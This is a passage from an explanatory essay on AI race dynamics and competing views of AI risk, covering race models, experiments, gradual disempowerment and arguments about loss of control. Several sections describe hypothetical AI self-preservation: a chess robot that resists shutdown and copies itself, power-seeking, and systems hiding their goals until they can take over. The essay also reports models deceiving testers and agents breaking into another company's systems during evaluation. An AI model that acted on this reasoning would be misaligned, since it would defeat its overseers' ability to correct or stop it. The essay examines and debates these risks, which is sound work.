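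Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that either can happen, depending on how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two firms can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Knowledge about safety advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop the technology. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within the limits of that knowledge, but once it goes beyond them, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

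Their result compares the danger with what a firm gains from speed. Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, both firms consider that gain worth the risk and race. If one firm will race regardless, the other gains 0.5 × 2, or 1, by racing too. So if the rate of disaster is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to do so alone, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so permanent racing by both can't last.

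So a very dangerous technology might be easier to restrain than a moderately dangerous one. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits and value future profits less than present ones, so they could still choose to run a small risk indefinitely, which would make an eventual disaster almost certain. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about harm to other people would be easier to restrain. Firms in the model also know exactly how great the danger is, whereas real developers disagree widely about it.

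Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide a new AI system for some time before releasing it, it can break an understanding and build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. A team that knows its rival's capability therefore learns only how close the race is. When developers can respond, the same knowledge lets each slow down on condition that the other does. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether openness helps.

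Rivalry doesn't always call for regulation, according to Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. They simulated a population of developers who copy whichever behaviour pays best. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. In a short race for a large prize, there are three possibilities:

- If the chance of a setback is below 33%, everyone does better on average when everyone is unsafe, and that is how developers behave.
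- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were safe, but developers become unsafe anyway.
- Above 78%, developers choose safety without any regulation.

The lower limit comes from the speed advantage. If all developers are unsafe, they collect the prize 1.5 times as fast, but only if they avoid a setback. They do worse than if all were safe once the chance of avoiding a setback falls below 1/1.5, or about 67%. The upper limit is higher because an unsafe developer also takes prizes from safe ones. In a very long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, safe developers do well across a much wider range of risks.

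Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range of risk and could be harmful below it. That is a sensible warning for most technologies, but in their main model a developer that suffers a setback loses only its winnings, so a disaster counts as no worse than losing the prize. A 30% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable however much faster the work went.

### Experiments with people

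*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on 338 people recruited online. Each participant ran an imaginary company competing against one other. In every round they chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth 100 units, but could lose everything if they had been unsafe. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

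Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no significant evidence for either prediction. They then looked for other patterns, which is weaker evidence because some patterns appear by chance. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had just acted unsafely, the odds that a participant would do so next were a little under twice as high, at least when the race was level and the participant had just acted safely.

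The effect in the title, that being behind makes unsafe choices more likely, is weaker. It was just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each person's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). The experiment also can't show that having a rival makes people less careful, because every participant had one. It supports the narrower idea that once a race is under way, one side's recklessness can make the other side more reckless.

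In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game in groups of two to five. Different models behaved very differently, and adding players had no consistent effect on how often they acted unsafely. Some models could recite the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race. The results are therefore weak evidence of what human developers would do, though they do not support the prediction that more competitors always means less care.

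### Harm when every system obeys its owner

All these models are about disasters that happen because somebody's AI goes wrong. Rivalry might also do lasting harm when no AI goes wrong in that sense, which is the case the easy-control test is about. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described one way this could happen in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies begin to use AI to manage themselves because it is faster and cheaper than human managers, and companies that keep people in charge lose business to them. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and their dealings become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need to stay alive.

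In this story, if one company refused to automate, another would take its place. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to the same result whichever agents take part, so making one AI safer or replacing one bad chief executive would change very little.

Critch's scenario is hard to believe if the AIs are perfectly obedient and everyone can see where things are heading. The owners don't want to die, and they could tell their AIs to stop or to help them negotiate an agreement to stop. The scenario would happen only if people noticed the danger too late or failed to agree. It may also require AIs that obey narrow instructions about profit while ignoring what their owners want more generally, which many researchers would call misaligned.

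*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for rivalry to cause harm, which doesn't require anyone to ignore an obvious emergency. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. People can also vote, strike and boycott, but those actions get much of their force from the need for people's labour.

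If AI can do almost all work better and more cheaply, companies that keep employing people will lose to companies that don't. People then lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because people would normally use their votes to protect their incomes, or their incomes to protect their political influence.

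The outcome might look like prosperity for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers think this could eventually lead to human extinction. They say that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

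The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from losing work to losing power. Pensioners in democracies have considerable political influence although most of them no longer work, and company owners have even more. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, and that no society has ever managed without workers. But this also means there is little evidence either way about what would happen in a society that did.

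Even without rivals, companies and governments would have reasons to automate. A monopoly would still like to cut its wage bill, and a dictator might prefer not to depend on soldiers who could refuse orders. But a monopoly or a single government could decide to keep people in important roles and bear the cost, while a company or country with rivals may be unable to do so for long. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a strong argument that rivalry makes restraint difficult, but a weaker argument that the harm would never happen without rivalry.

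The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, made a more general argument in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, a history in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, and among billions of people a few would have used it.

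According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone disapproves of, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would act destructively even if it badly harmed them.

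Different dangerous technologies call for different remedies. Stopping people from using homemade nuclear bombs would require extremely effective policing inside every country. Stronger global governance would be more useful against a weapon that gave a great advantage to whoever attacked first, or an activity that benefited each country but was ruinous when all of them did it. AI could resemble any of these. Powerful open-weight models that anyone could use to make weapons would be closest to the homemade bombs, while a race between states for superintelligence would be closer to the weapon that rewards attacking first.

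Effective global governance might not prevent every disaster Bostrom describes, because some technologies could cause one before anyone knew they were dangerous. People therefore go too far when they summarise him, as they sometimes do, as saying that dangerous technology destroys civilisation only where such governance is missing. A world government could miss the danger too, though it might be better placed to insist on caution. Bostrom also presents his claim as a hypothesis and doesn't try to prove that a civilisation-destroying technology can be invented. Governance strong enough to deal with every such technology would bring dangers of its own, including tyranny.

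The harm from a black ball would also have two causes, the invention and the world it arrives in. But people can't undo an invention, so Bostrom's argument implies that most of the practical effort should go into how the world is organised.

### Whether safety costs speed

The race models all depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety level from its score, and the players in the experiment move half a step further when they are unsafe. Nobody measured these numbers in real AI development.

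A small change to the Armstrong model shows how much the penalty for safety matters. Suppose each unit of safety sets a team back only a fraction *k* of a point instead of a whole point. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety level becomes the gap divided by (*k* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the original penalty gives a safety level of 0.2. Halving the penalty doubles the safety level to 0.4, the same effect as halving the enmity or doubling the gap. At a fifth of the original penalty, the leader reaches complete safety, and with no penalty, even the bitterest rivals would have no reason to neglect safety.

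Some kinds of safety work probably don't put developers at much of a disadvantage. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that systems might need some safety to work in the real world at all. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files. Sam Altman has similarly said that alignment research can also make models more capable, although he has an interest in saying so. Competition could even encourage this kind of safety work.

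Other precautions almost by definition slow a developer down. Spending three months on extra tests before training a larger model delays that model by three months, unless the tests save time later. Withholding a powerful system because nobody can tell whether it is safe puts the developer at an even greater disadvantage, and brings no commercial benefit if the system turns out to have been harmless. These may be the most important precautions against a misaligned superintelligence, because a system that seems helpful and reliable could satisfy customers while still having dangerous goals. Competition could therefore make AI products steadily better behaved in everyday use while making developers less and less willing to pause to check for this rarer and more serious problem.

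## The view that advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it

People who think advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it expect that even a careful company with no rivals would lose control of a superintelligence built with current methods. In most models of the AI race, by contrast, enough care makes the technology safe. The case for expecting a loss of control combines a general argument about capable machines that have goals, which is older than today's chatbots, with claims about how companies now make AI.

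### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

The general argument comes largely from Steve Omohundro, whose theory of AI "drives" influenced Barrat. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. When he presented the argument at a conference in 2008, his main example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

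Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. He says his argument applies whatever the goal is, and whether the makers use neural networks or some other design. A chess robot, for example, would have a reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. If its makers blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not.

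An advanced AI would also have a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. That change would be a disaster by the agent's original goal, so the agent should try to prevent it.

Resistance to shutdown follows in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chess robot would win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and that its operators have a 50% chance of switching it off tomorrow. Its expected number of wins is then 500. Copying itself to another computer would raise that number to 600 if it cut the chance of shutdown to 40%. Nothing in the robot's goal counts against making the copy, or against taking other people's energy and computers, which would help it play more chess.

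The makers could add a penalty worth 200 wins for resisting shutdown, and the robot would then let them switch it off. But the same penalty would be too small for a robot that expected to win 10,000 more games, because it would gain 1,000 wins by resisting. Omohundro thought careful design could work, and he hoped people would build human values into these machines along with intelligence.

He also has to explain why a machine would pursue its goal so consistently. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, you could drive in circles forever without being better off. He argues that a machine able to inspect itself would find and remove such inconsistencies. This is probably the weakest part of his argument, because a machine could have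 consistent preferences and still prefer obeying its operators to anything else.

### How far a machine would go for power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power is useful for most goals from the claim that AIs would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He accepts that AIs may well be misaligned to some degree, but an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned without being a threat to anyone.

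The chess robot with the inadequate penalty is an example of what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", in which an AI values some goal so much that the gains it can achieve outweigh whatever value it places on people staying in charge. Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect real systems to be like this.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Omohundro's idea mathematically. He considers an agent with randomly generated goals and works out what it would probably do. Often the theory can't predict the agent's choice. Whether it would prefer a laboratory or a fleet of ships, for instance, depends on its goals. Absolute or near-absolute power, though, would help with almost any goal, so the theory predicts more about a superintelligence with a good chance of taking over than about a weaker system. But developers don't choose goals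 at random, and Tarsney is not sure how hard it would be to train away an unwanted desire for power.

### Why intelligence might not bring benevolence

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from 2012, holds that being good at achieving goals has no built-in connection with which goals one has. If so, a machine clever enough to take over the world might not be wise enough to refrain, contrary to what many people assume. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compares a misaligned AI to a capable psychopath in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Such a person knows what others consider right and can pretend to care when it suits them.

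The thesis doesn't rule out that training could make an AI benevolent. Older warnings, like Barrat's about the AI told to eliminate cancer, often relied on machines that took orders too literally. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, the AI gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about how a much more capable system would act, since Aguirre's psychopath could have given the same answer.

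### Why a careful builder might fail

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI today. People write the instructions for ordinary software, but for a modern AI model they write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces the outputs they want. Nobody writes the model's goals or can simply look them up afterwards.

Good behaviour in training can come from the wrong goal. Thorstad describes a simple game-playing AI that learned to open chests with keys. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had gone along with opening chests in training, so the training hadn't separated the two goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

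Engineers usually find such faults by trial and error. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), however, many people who fear loss of control believe that nobody could undo the activation of a misaligned superintelligence. By Omohundro's reasoning, it would resist any attempt to change its goals. Developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems, but tests on those systems would not reproduce the situation that matters, in which an AI has a real chance to take over.

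Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the book's comparison of AI development with space missions. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until their probe enters its atmosphere. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its engineers failed to anticipate something, even though, unlike AI developers, they had an exact theory of how to get there.

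On the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers are in a worse position than the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. Scientists understood the reactor, and the operators had a safety manual, which they neglected. Nobody could yet write such a manual for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win the race to build one, because an AI doesn't get its preferences from whoever is closest to it.

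Their claim is about present methods, so they would expect even a developer with no rivals to fail if it spent the extra years on more of the same training and testing.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on analogies and offering no theory that data could refute. The criticism is fair about the last step of their argument, because anyone who tested it on a real superintelligence would learn the answer too late. Researchers can test the earlier steps more easily, by checking how often training gives models unintended goals and whether they can detect a goal that a colleague has deliberately hidden in a model.

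### Why the winner might not stay in control

Aguirre's version of the argument, in *Control Inversion* (2025), does not require the AI to have bad goals. He distinguishes alignment from control. To control an AI, he says, people must be able to understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A kind and wise superintelligence could be well aligned yet outside anyone's control.

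If the AI's goals conflict with its owners', the owners have to control an opponent that is faster and more capable than they are. If the goals agree, the AI is still faster. Aguirre compares the owner to the chief executive of a growing company who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the normal rate, so that the staff do nearly a year's work in what feels to the executive like a week. The executive could go on approving the staff's decisions but could hardly understand them.

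The comparison works well for day-to-day supervision but less well for shutdown. Shareholders can dismiss managers even if they don't follow the managers' daily decisions. The owners of a superintelligence could likewise shut it down if it let them, so even Aguirre's argument depends partly on the AI's goals.

He also argues that competition pushes developers to hand over control and neglect safeguards. This argument applies only if developers have rivals, so it can't support the claim that AI would be dangerous without competition.

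Aguirre concludes that no government or other human group can win the race to superintelligence. Whoever built the first one "would not control or possess it for long if at all". Rivals would have reason to attack whether or not the builder had lost control, since an uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone and a controlled one would let the builder threaten them. Unless someone stops the race, Aguirre expects it to end in a catastrophic war or in victory for the AI.

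However, he allows that people might in theory keep control if they used formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to stay within certain limits, and increased the systems' abilities slowly. He thinks companies would have to almost completely reverse how they work now to do this.

### Coordination in order to stop

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the inspectors at Barrat's international agency would have to reject every superintelligence built with present methods. Developers and states would still need to coordinate, but they would have to agree that nobody builds one.

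Yudkowsky and Soares think that stopping is possible and that the main obstacle is that leaders do not see the danger. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they say that policymakers in Washington often believe the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem. They also doubt that an international collaboration to build superintelligence would be enough.

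AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) is slightly more hopeful about a joint project, saying that people could in principle build AGI and remain in charge, but only through a deliberate international effort. A careful builder would also have to prevent leaks and theft, because anyone with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards with further training. Doing this to Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees.

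Governments would also have less incentive to race if they believed that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that was sure of this would see nothing to gain by winning or by cheating on an agreement to stop, but one that gave itself even a 20% chance of keeping control might still be tempted. An agreement that relied on shared fear would therefore be fragile, and states would need ways to verify that others were complying.

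### Whether dangerous designs are likely

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He supported research on AI safety and agreed that a very intelligent system could have a bizarre goal, but he doubted that people would build such a system.

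One of his objections is that counting possible designs doesn't show which ones will be built. An aeroplane with 100 windows, each open or closed, has more than 10³⁰ possible arrangements, and only one has every window closed. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows closed, because engineers want them closed. Likewise, he argues, even if most possible goals would make an AI dangerous, developers will be trying to give it safe ones.

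Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that engineers know how to close a window and can see whether it is closed. They think developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend and can't see whether they have succeeded.

Garfinkel answers this kind of worry by arguing that an AI's goals and abilities develop together. If developers rewarded a cleaning robot only for removing dust, it might rip open the sofa cushions to find more. Nobody would want that robot, so its makers would have to teach it what people want from a cleaner before they had a useful product. On this view, companies can't build a highly capable system first and look for a way to give it good goals later.

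He accepts that this may not be enough. The plans of a city-planning AI might look good for years even if its goals were slightly wrong. Its makers' alignment methods would then be good enough to produce an AI people would use, but not to make it safe.

A system might also conceal its goals until it was powerful enough to act on them, which writers on AI risk call a treacherous turn. Garfinkel expected gradual progress, during which developers would notice weaker systems trying and failing to deceive people, as children do when they learn to lie. He conceded that this protection would weaken if progress were sudden.

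Models have since deceived their testers, according to *Keep the Future Human*, so developers have had some of the warning Garfinkel expected. He hoped they would not "plough ahead" after such a warning. A developer with no rivals could stop and look for the cause, but one in a race might fix the visible problem and carry on. If Garfinkel is right that dangerous systems will give early warnings, rivalry accounts for more of the danger than Yudkowsky and Soares think.

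### Whether trained systems are easy to control

The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic than Garfinkel. In 2023 Pope won a $50,000 essay prize for criticising the idea that AI might suddenly become much more capable and abandon human values, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, he and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

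Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, yet most children absorb the values of their culture fairly well. AI developers can inspect and directly adjust every number in a model, reset its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope argue that if a model were secretly planning murder, training would tend to dismantle the circuits involved and reuse them to improve its performance. Each generation of controllable AI could then help people control the next.

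*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* argues that having all of a model's numbers is very different from understanding what they do. Research on understanding them is slow, and developers might build a superintelligence before that research is finished.

*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a longer reply, objects that their evidence comes from language models. A different kind of AI might keep learning while it works, as people do, and so could change after its makers test it. Belrose answered in the comments that the argument needs only a way to adjust the system's internals directly, and that developers could include further learning in their tests. Another commenter pointed out that having each generation of AI align the next works if each AI is truly aligned. If an AI behaves well only because people are monitoring it, they can't rely on it to align a more capable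 successor.

Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the reasoning from counting possible goals would also imply that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible ones. An enormous number of rules fit those 992 answers but give wrong answers to almost all the other problems, yet the network learned a rule that also worked on new problems.

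In another experiment, researchers showed that bad rules of this sort exist by deliberately producing networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and little better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided those networks and found one that was right 98.5% of the time. Training therefore favours some solutions very strongly, so the number of bad solutions is a poor guide to how likely training is to find one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) accepts that the argument works only if there is no good reason to expect training to select the rarer kind of solution.

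Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of AI systems spontaneously scheming against people is perhaps 0.1% or less. But success on tests is weaker evidence about an AI's motives than about its arithmetic. Researchers can check whether a network adds correctly by giving it problems it has not seen. However, as one critic wrote in a comment on their essay, an AI with almost any hidden goal would do best to give the right answers during training, and it could do the same in tests. Test results are still some evidence about motives, and neither 0.1% nor Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of failure seems justified by what people know about training.

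Even an easy method of controlling AI would protect only those who used it. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* lists ambition, curiosity and the belief that making subservient minds is wrong among the reasons someone might deliberately build an AI with strong desires of its own. A single careful developer would not do this, but if there are many developers, one of them might.

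### Which steps depend on how people build AI

Some parts of the case would apply to any capable agent, while others could change with a new design or a better training method.

| Step in the argument | Would it hold for any capable agent? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and resources help with most goals | Yes, if the agent has lasting goals in the outside world | Building systems without such goals |
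| Intelligence does not guarantee benevolence | Yes | Nothing, though training might still produce benevolence |
| The agent would disempower people to get what it wants | No | Other values that outweigh the gain |
| Developers can't choose or check its goals | No | Better training, or better ways to read a model |
| Nobody can correct the first serious failure | Only if the agent is already powerful enough to resist | Slower progress and early warnings |
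| People can't follow its decisions closely | Yes, if it is much faster and more capable | Good goals would make this less dangerous |

The steps that hold for any agent don't establish how likely a disaster is. Yudkowsky and Soares need the steps about training for that, and those are the ones new research could overturn. "Dangerous in itself" therefore fits superintelligence made by today's methods better than it fits every machine people could build.

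Developers could avoid the first step by building AI that answers questions and has no lasting goals of its own. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the likely economic value of goal-directed systems as a reason developers might not be content with that. An AI that can run a project from start to finish is worth more to a company than one that only gives advice.

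A developer without rivals could accept the lower profits or take the slow route through formal verification that Aguirre describes. Competition would make either choice much harder, so it could still matter a great deal even if no amount of care can make present methods safe.

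## The view that AI is benign or can be kept under control

Several prominent scientists, investors and writers think AI is close to harmless, or that ordinary institutions can make it so. If they are right, a race to build it is just competition, and slowing down means waiting longer for cures and economic growth. Some of them want governments to leave developers alone, while others distrust the developers and think fear of AI draws attention away from them.

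### Merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whom Barrat interviewed in 2000, thinks AI won't become humanity's rival because people will merge with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to reach human level by 2029. During the 2030s, tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect people's brains to computers, and people would use the extra capacity as naturally as their own neurons. By 2045, human intelligence would have grown about a millionfold. Kurzweil sees smartphones as an early stage of this merger.

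Barrat answers that enhanced humans would not be reliably safe either. More intelligence need not make a person less greedy or cruel, and an army might be among the first to buy the enhancements. Kurzweil partly agrees. In a 2014 essay for *Time*, he wrote that the most important way to keep AI safe is to improve human government and institutions, and he took the long decline in violence as a sign that they do improve. But his answer does not remove the danger, which it attributes mainly to people.

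Another problem is that, on his timetable, machines reach human level several years before people can merge with them. An intelligence explosion in those years could leave people far behind. A developer with no rivals could hold its machines back until the medical technology was ready. Competing developers would find that much harder, since brain implants need years of safety trials and a new AI model does not. Even after the merger, the biological part of an enhanced person might be the slow part, like the executive in Aguirre's comparison, and a company that left it out could work faster.

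Kurzweil has a strong reason not to delay AI. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when each year of research would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. A delay would mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. He also finds it reassuring that billions of people use AI, so it isn't held by just one or two groups. This is part of the case for decentralisation.

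### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them those desires along with their intelligence. A machine that people designed has no such history, so he sees no reason why an intelligent one would want to take over.

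Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who long led AI research at Meta, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case that year in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article. They wrote that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. LeCun often adds that even among humans, the cleverest are not usually the ones who most want to rule.

But a machine can seek resources without any ambition. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off because it can win more games if it stays on. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is much the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a very intelligent machine might not care whether people live.

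Pinker's latest essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills almost everyone. He quotes it as the kind of forecast he disbelieves. Yet the AI in the story shows no interest in ruling anybody. It is covering the land with factories and solar panels, and it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". The story may be far-fetched for other reasons, but an AI would not need an evolved desire for dominance to behave that way.

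Yann LeCun argues that engineers can keep AI under control. In an online discussion in 2019, Stuart Russell argued that even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that the reason would vanish once the coffee arrived. He thought only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and said they could add further terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved. He has since proposed "objective-driven" AI, with built-in guardrails that restrict every plan the system considers.

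LeCun's solution requires developers to choose an objective and know that the machine is following it. He doesn't believe today's language models allow this. He told audiences in 2023 that such models were not controllable, and in late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company working on a different design. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view of today's models. But LeCun thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI, so engineers will need a better design anyway, and unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects it to be controllable.

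Pinker also argues against stories in which an AI takes an order too literally. He says they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire human brains but can't work out what people meant. GPT-4o's refusal of Russell's tumour plan supports his point that a capable AI would understand what people meant, but by his own distinction, an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too.

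He is also confident that developers will test their machines, because modern societies have become so careful. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs. People who predict disaster tend to forget this. But the record supports regulation at least as much as optimism, and it came from accidents that left plenty of survivors to learn from them. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

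Another remark in the essay shows how much Pinker's view depends on who is building AI. He grants that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, tamperproof and in charge of everything, but says the straightforward solution is "Don't build one." That advice is enough for a single developer, but if there are dozens, someone has to make sure that none of them builds it, a task Barrat wants to give an international agency.

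The 2019 essay is partly out of date, because Pinker described AI systems as confined to narrow problems that needed no abstract reasoning, which was a fair description of many systems then but isn't now. His argument about motives doesn't rely on that description, and he has not given up the argument. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander, who has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been dishonourable. In November, in an interview with Michael Shermer titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), Pinker returned to the question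 of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

If Pinker is right about motives, any danger in a race comes from what people do with AI, which he thinks depends much more on norms and laws than on technology. He points out that governments jailed and guillotined thinkers when people still wrote with quills, while the countries with the most advanced technology now tend to be the freest. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment seriously challenges this view, because a race to automate could weaken free institutions without anyone attacking them directly.

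### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and say this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave in Seoul in July 2026.

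*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy slowly because a technology has to pass through several stages first. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people adopt the products early, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Narayanan's slides on the paper give the examples of a language model, a code editor that uses it, individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and finally software tailored closely to each user. The last stages are usually the slowest. An AI might speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. These delays are frustrating, but they give people time to notice problems and respond.

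Slow adoption does less to hold back harm. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on AI, while a criminal can start using it the same day. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson found the economic argument persuasive but not the optimism about risk. He thinks that AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that governments may have to take extraordinary steps, such as forbidding companies to sell some products.

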